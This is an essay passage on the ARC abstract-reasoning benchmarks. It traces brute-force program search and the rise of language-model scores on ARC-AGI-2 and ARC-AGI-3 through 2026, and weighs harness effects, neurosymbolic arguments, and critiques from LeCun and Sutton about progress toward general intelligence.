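A model trained on text about almost everything may look general because it has seen something similar to every question. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule they follow and apply it to a new grid.

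Here is an easy puzzle in the same style. Letters stand for colours and dots for empty squares.

```
Example 1               Example 2                 Test

. . . . R               G G G .                   . . . .
. B . . .  →  . B       . . G .  →  G G G         R . . Y  →  ?
. B B . .     B B       . . . .     G . .         R . . .
. . . . .               B . . .                   R R . .
```

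The rule is to cut out the largest shape and mirror it from left to right. The first example also fits a quarter turn anticlockwise, but the second doesn't, because a quarter turn would make the green shape taller than it is wide. In the test, the red L becomes a J.

A person usually sees such a rule quickly. A symbolic program can find it by search if somebody has written suitable operations, such as "cut out the largest shape" and "mirror left to right". The program tries each operation, then each pair, and keeps any that turn every example input into its output.

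Johan Sokrates Wind won the first ARC competition, held in 2020 on the data-science site Kaggle, with a much more elaborate program of this kind. He wrote 142 operations on grids, and the program searched through combinations of them by brute force. There are about 20,000 possible sequences of two operations, 2.9 million of three and 400 million of four. His program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. Together, the 2020 entries solved 49%, counting every puzzle that at least one program got right. All of them used some form of program search.

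GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles when given them directly. So in 2020, hand-written operations and brute-force search did far better than language models on a test designed to measure general intelligence. But Wind had studied the public puzzles and chosen his program's operations to suit them, so much of the program's ability came from him.

Chollet and his colleagues concluded that brute force could solve too many of the original puzzles. In March 2025 they released ARC-AGI-2, which left out the kinds that brute-force programs had solved. In the new puzzles, several rules may act together, one part of the grid may determine which rule applies to another, or a symbol may have a meaning that only the examples reveal. Solutions therefore tend to need longer sequences of operations, including some that nobody has thought to write. Wind's program scored 17% on a set of original puzzles and 1.6%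 on the new ones. The leading language models also scored in the low single digits at first, so the redesign did not favour them.

### The record on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

Learned models improved quickly on ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that people with no preparation had solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%.

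ARC-AGI-3 penalises brute force directly. At launch, the score for each completed level was:

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If a capable first-time player needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI gets 1% for the level, not 10%. A perfect score therefore requires finishing the games in few actions. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored only 48% on the public games.

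The table's results come from the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that now runs the tests, except the March 2026 score, which comes from The Decoder's report.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Best Kaggle entry | 24% | — |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | — |
| Late 2025 | Refinement program using Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | — |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | — | 0.37% |
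| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | — | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's adapter | — | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

The July scores are from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the November scores are from its *Results*, whose latest entry is dated 20 November 2026. Several other models passed 97% on ARC-AGI-3 that autumn. Those scores are close to Astra's 99.9%, so they probably come from a similar setup, and comparing them with the model's 62.7% would be unwise.

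Program search is still used, in a new form. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls the "refinement loop" the year's main theme. In this loop, a system proposes a solution to a puzzle, gets feedback and revises it. In some versions, a language model writes candidate programs and the loop keeps the better ones. A language model can write a new operation for the puzzle it is solving, whereas Wind's program could only combine the operations he had given it.

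The same report notes that networks with as few as 7 million parameters and no previous training on text achieved competitive results. These networks are as narrow as a chess program, so a good ARC score is not enough to show that a system is general. The scores of large models matter because the same models can also do many other tasks.

### How much of Astra's score came from the model

GPT-6 Astra's two scores in September 2026 came from different harnesses, the programs that pass a model the state of the game and send back its moves. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider's adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long conversations to make room.

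OpenAI had complained about the official setup in July. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explained that the harness then discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history became too long. As a result, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, kept having to work out the game again. Turning on two memory features raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it used standard settings to make comparisons between companies fair.

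Both sides had a point, and ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score. Changing the model and the harness one at a time gives a rough idea of what each contributed. In the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, so the better model added about 55 points. Switching Astra to the adapter added about 37 more. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Sol's 7.8% directly with Astra's 99.9%, which credits the model with both gains. It also notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", well above its best score in the standard harness.

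The title of that article goes too far. The adapter gives Astra memory, but it contains no rules or strategies for any game. The Decoder describes a harness that did contain them, which is much more like a hand-built expert system. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a harness written for a familiar game and scored 97.1% on that game, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The adapter, by contrast, worked across games whose rules its designers had not built in.

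Memory also isn't enough without a capable model. GPT-5.6 Sol had very similar features in July but scored only 38.3%. That score was on the public games and Astra's was on a different set, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the gap is very large.

### Whether these systems are partly symbolic

Gary Marcus argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) that chatbots had moved towards neurosymbolic AI, citing their use of code. A Python interpreter follows explicit rules exactly, so a chatbot that answers a question by writing and running a program uses a symbolic system for part of the work. Marcus pointed out that the companies now getting better results this way had promised to reach general intelligence by enlarging neural networks. Bennett similarly classifies OpenAI's o3 as a hybrid because it combines a learned network with structured, step-by-step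 reasoning, and argues that an artificial scientist will need a fusion of methods.

The model itself writes the programs and decides when to use them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives an example from a third harness, PRO-LONG, in which Astra could run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote four programs that a team of people would have had to write in the 1980s. The first found routes, the second handled combat, the third predicted the guards' patrols, and the fourth checked Astra's predictions against what happened in the game.

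These positions are largely compatible. Marcus is right that explicit rules and search are still useful. But people wrote the rules in MYCIN and the assertions in Cyc, and Astra's tools are no evidence that writing knowledge by hand can scale, because the interpreter, though hand-written, contains no knowledge of mazes or guards.

Astra's 99.9% suggests that a learned model doesn't need outside symbolic tools to reason reliably, because the adapter adds memory but doesn't let the model run code. However, Astra's notes in the standard harness look symbolic. ARC Prize found that Astra had invented a compact notation to record where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take. One note read "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the player's position, what they are carrying and which way they are facing.

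Newell and Simon would have recognised this as an expression that designates something, since Astra's later moves depend on it. Their claim that general intelligence requires symbols may therefore be partly right, though their expectation that people would write the symbols has held up badly. A sceptic could answer that the notes are only more text from the same network. Nobody has settled how much of Astra's reasoning depends on them.

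Task-specific code can still beat general models where people know the task in advance. In November 2026 Unizen AI, a Swedish company, announced that its engine, running on a laptop without a language model, had scored 79.86 out of 100 on ASI-Bench, a set of 60 research tasks. The best published result for a language model given only the objective and the data was 51.6. The company scored itself and the result is not on the official leaderboard, so it may not be accurate. Even if it is, it came from mathematical models built for each task, and a new task would need a new model.

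### The old argument, aimed at language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that language models had a built-in flaw. They produce one token at a time, and each carries some risk of taking the answer off course. If that risk is e, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is:

(1 − e)^n

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 500-token answer has less than a 1% chance of being right. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can never recover from one. But models trained to reason often notice a mistake and go back, and they have produced formal proofs many thousands of lines long, which would be practically impossible if the calculation described them correctly.

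LeCun also argues that a system cannot learn how the physical world works from text alone. He estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much information through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. This argument is better than his other one, although much of what the eyes take in is repetitive and current models also train on images. It applies most directly to robots and much less to mathematics or programming.

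Rich Sutton's criticism was more surprising, because many people regarded language models as the best confirmation of his bitter lesson. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that language models use a great deal of computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge. They learn what a person would say, and he thinks real intelligence has to learn what happens when it acts. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, as search and learning had overtaken hand-written knowledge.

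Reinforcement learning partly answers Sutton, since a model trained this way learns from the results of its attempts. But most of that learning happens before release. After release, the model can use what it finds out during a conversation or a game, but its parameters usually stay the same. A person, by contrast, becomes a better chess player by playing every week for a year.

The main evidence on how widely researchers share these doubts is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). Landymore reports in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* that 76% of respondents said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

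The survey asked how likely it was that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI. The question covered all current approaches, but headlines such as The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* mentioned only language models. Because it asked about scaling up, someone who expected AGI to come from language models with a few new ideas could also have answered "unlikely". The 475 respondents were mostly academics, and they answered before the models of 2026 existed.

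The survey also asked what share of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. About six in ten of those who answered put it at half or more. It isn't obvious how to measure that share, because a language model that writes and runs a search program could count as almost entirely learned or as half symbolic. Still, many researchers expected symbolic techniques to matter, though their answers don't support the idea that those techniques alone would be enough.

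### What carries over from Deep Blue

The argument against hand-built systems had five premises. Some apply almost unchanged to language models, while others depended on people having to write the rules.

| Premise | Does it apply to language models? |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence requires breadth | Yes, because this follows from the definition |
| A system needs suitable representations for each domain | Yes, but it can learn them, and some carry over to new domains |
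| More computing power does not supply missing representations | Not in general: more training can supply them, given suitable data |
| People cannot write them for every domain | True, but nobody has to write them |
| The system cannot produce them for itself | Partly: it can write notes and tools, but seldom changes its own parameters |

Models differ greatly in how far their learned skills carry over. In ARC Prize's November table, Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 57.5% on ARC-AGI-2, which would have been the best score a year earlier, but only 0.42% on ARC-AGI-3. A small model from Thinking Machines scored 81.7% and 2.55% on the same two tests. These models can infer a rule from examples but largely fail when they have to discover one by acting. Bennett wrote in 2025 that large models like GPT-4 "struggle with novelty and always will". That prediction already looks doubtful for the leading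 systems, though he could reply that Astra is closer to the hybrids he favours than to GPT-4.

The biggest difference is the effect of computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year, better hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on hardware grows 2.5 times, and improved methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. Multiplying 1.5, 2.5 and 3 gives about 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". Hardware and spending together contribute a factor of 3.75, compared with 3 from improved methods, and companies cannot increase their spending at that rate forever.

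Nobody knows how much ability another decade of such growth would add. If each equal gain in ability takes ten times as much effective compute, as each gain of about 240 rating points did in chess, ability would grow steadily. If ability is proportional to effective compute, it would grow exponentially. Genewein and colleagues consider both possible, and say that current methods could also reach their natural limits by the end of this decade.

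Language models face a shortage of suitable data and feedback, which is a different shortage from the one that held back Cyc. High-quality text may run out, but Genewein and colleagues suggest that models could instead learn from the results of their own actions, in simulations and in the real world. Like AlphaZero's self-play, this works best where a computer can check the result.

According to The Decoder's summary, the AAAI panel's list of weaknesses includes long-term planning, continuous learning, human-like structured memory of events, and an understanding of cause and effect in the physical world. Astra's games show progress in planning and in working out how an unfamiliar environment behaves, but they are short and happen on a screen. The old objection still applies most clearly to continuous learning.

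### Broad, but not clearly superintelligent

Chollet had said that a rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The best score then rose from below 1% to above 99% in about six months, though the harness also changed. Astra also learned the games efficiently, using fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels when run in the adapter at its highest reasoning setting.

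When Astra launched, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people might look back on it as the model that marked the arrival of AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports objections from independent researchers, mostly about the company's harness. ARC Prize called Astra a step change but declined to call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It had warned at the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

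Efficiency depends on whether we count actions or money. Astra needed few actions in each game, but its 99.9% run cost almost $19,000. ARC Prize estimated that the electricity a human brain uses costs less than a tenth of a cent per game. A high price limits how many problems anyone can afford to give a system, though it doesn't make the system less general.

Superintelligence is a much higher standard than matching people at games, especially if the comparison is with large organisations, as Genewein and colleagues propose. Today's best models exceed most experts in parts of mathematics and programming, but a company or research institute also chooses its own problems, learns from years of experience and changes course when its plans fail. No ARC test measures these abilities. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and self-improvement, because once the best model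 scores 100% on a benchmark, the benchmark can't measure how far models still have to go.
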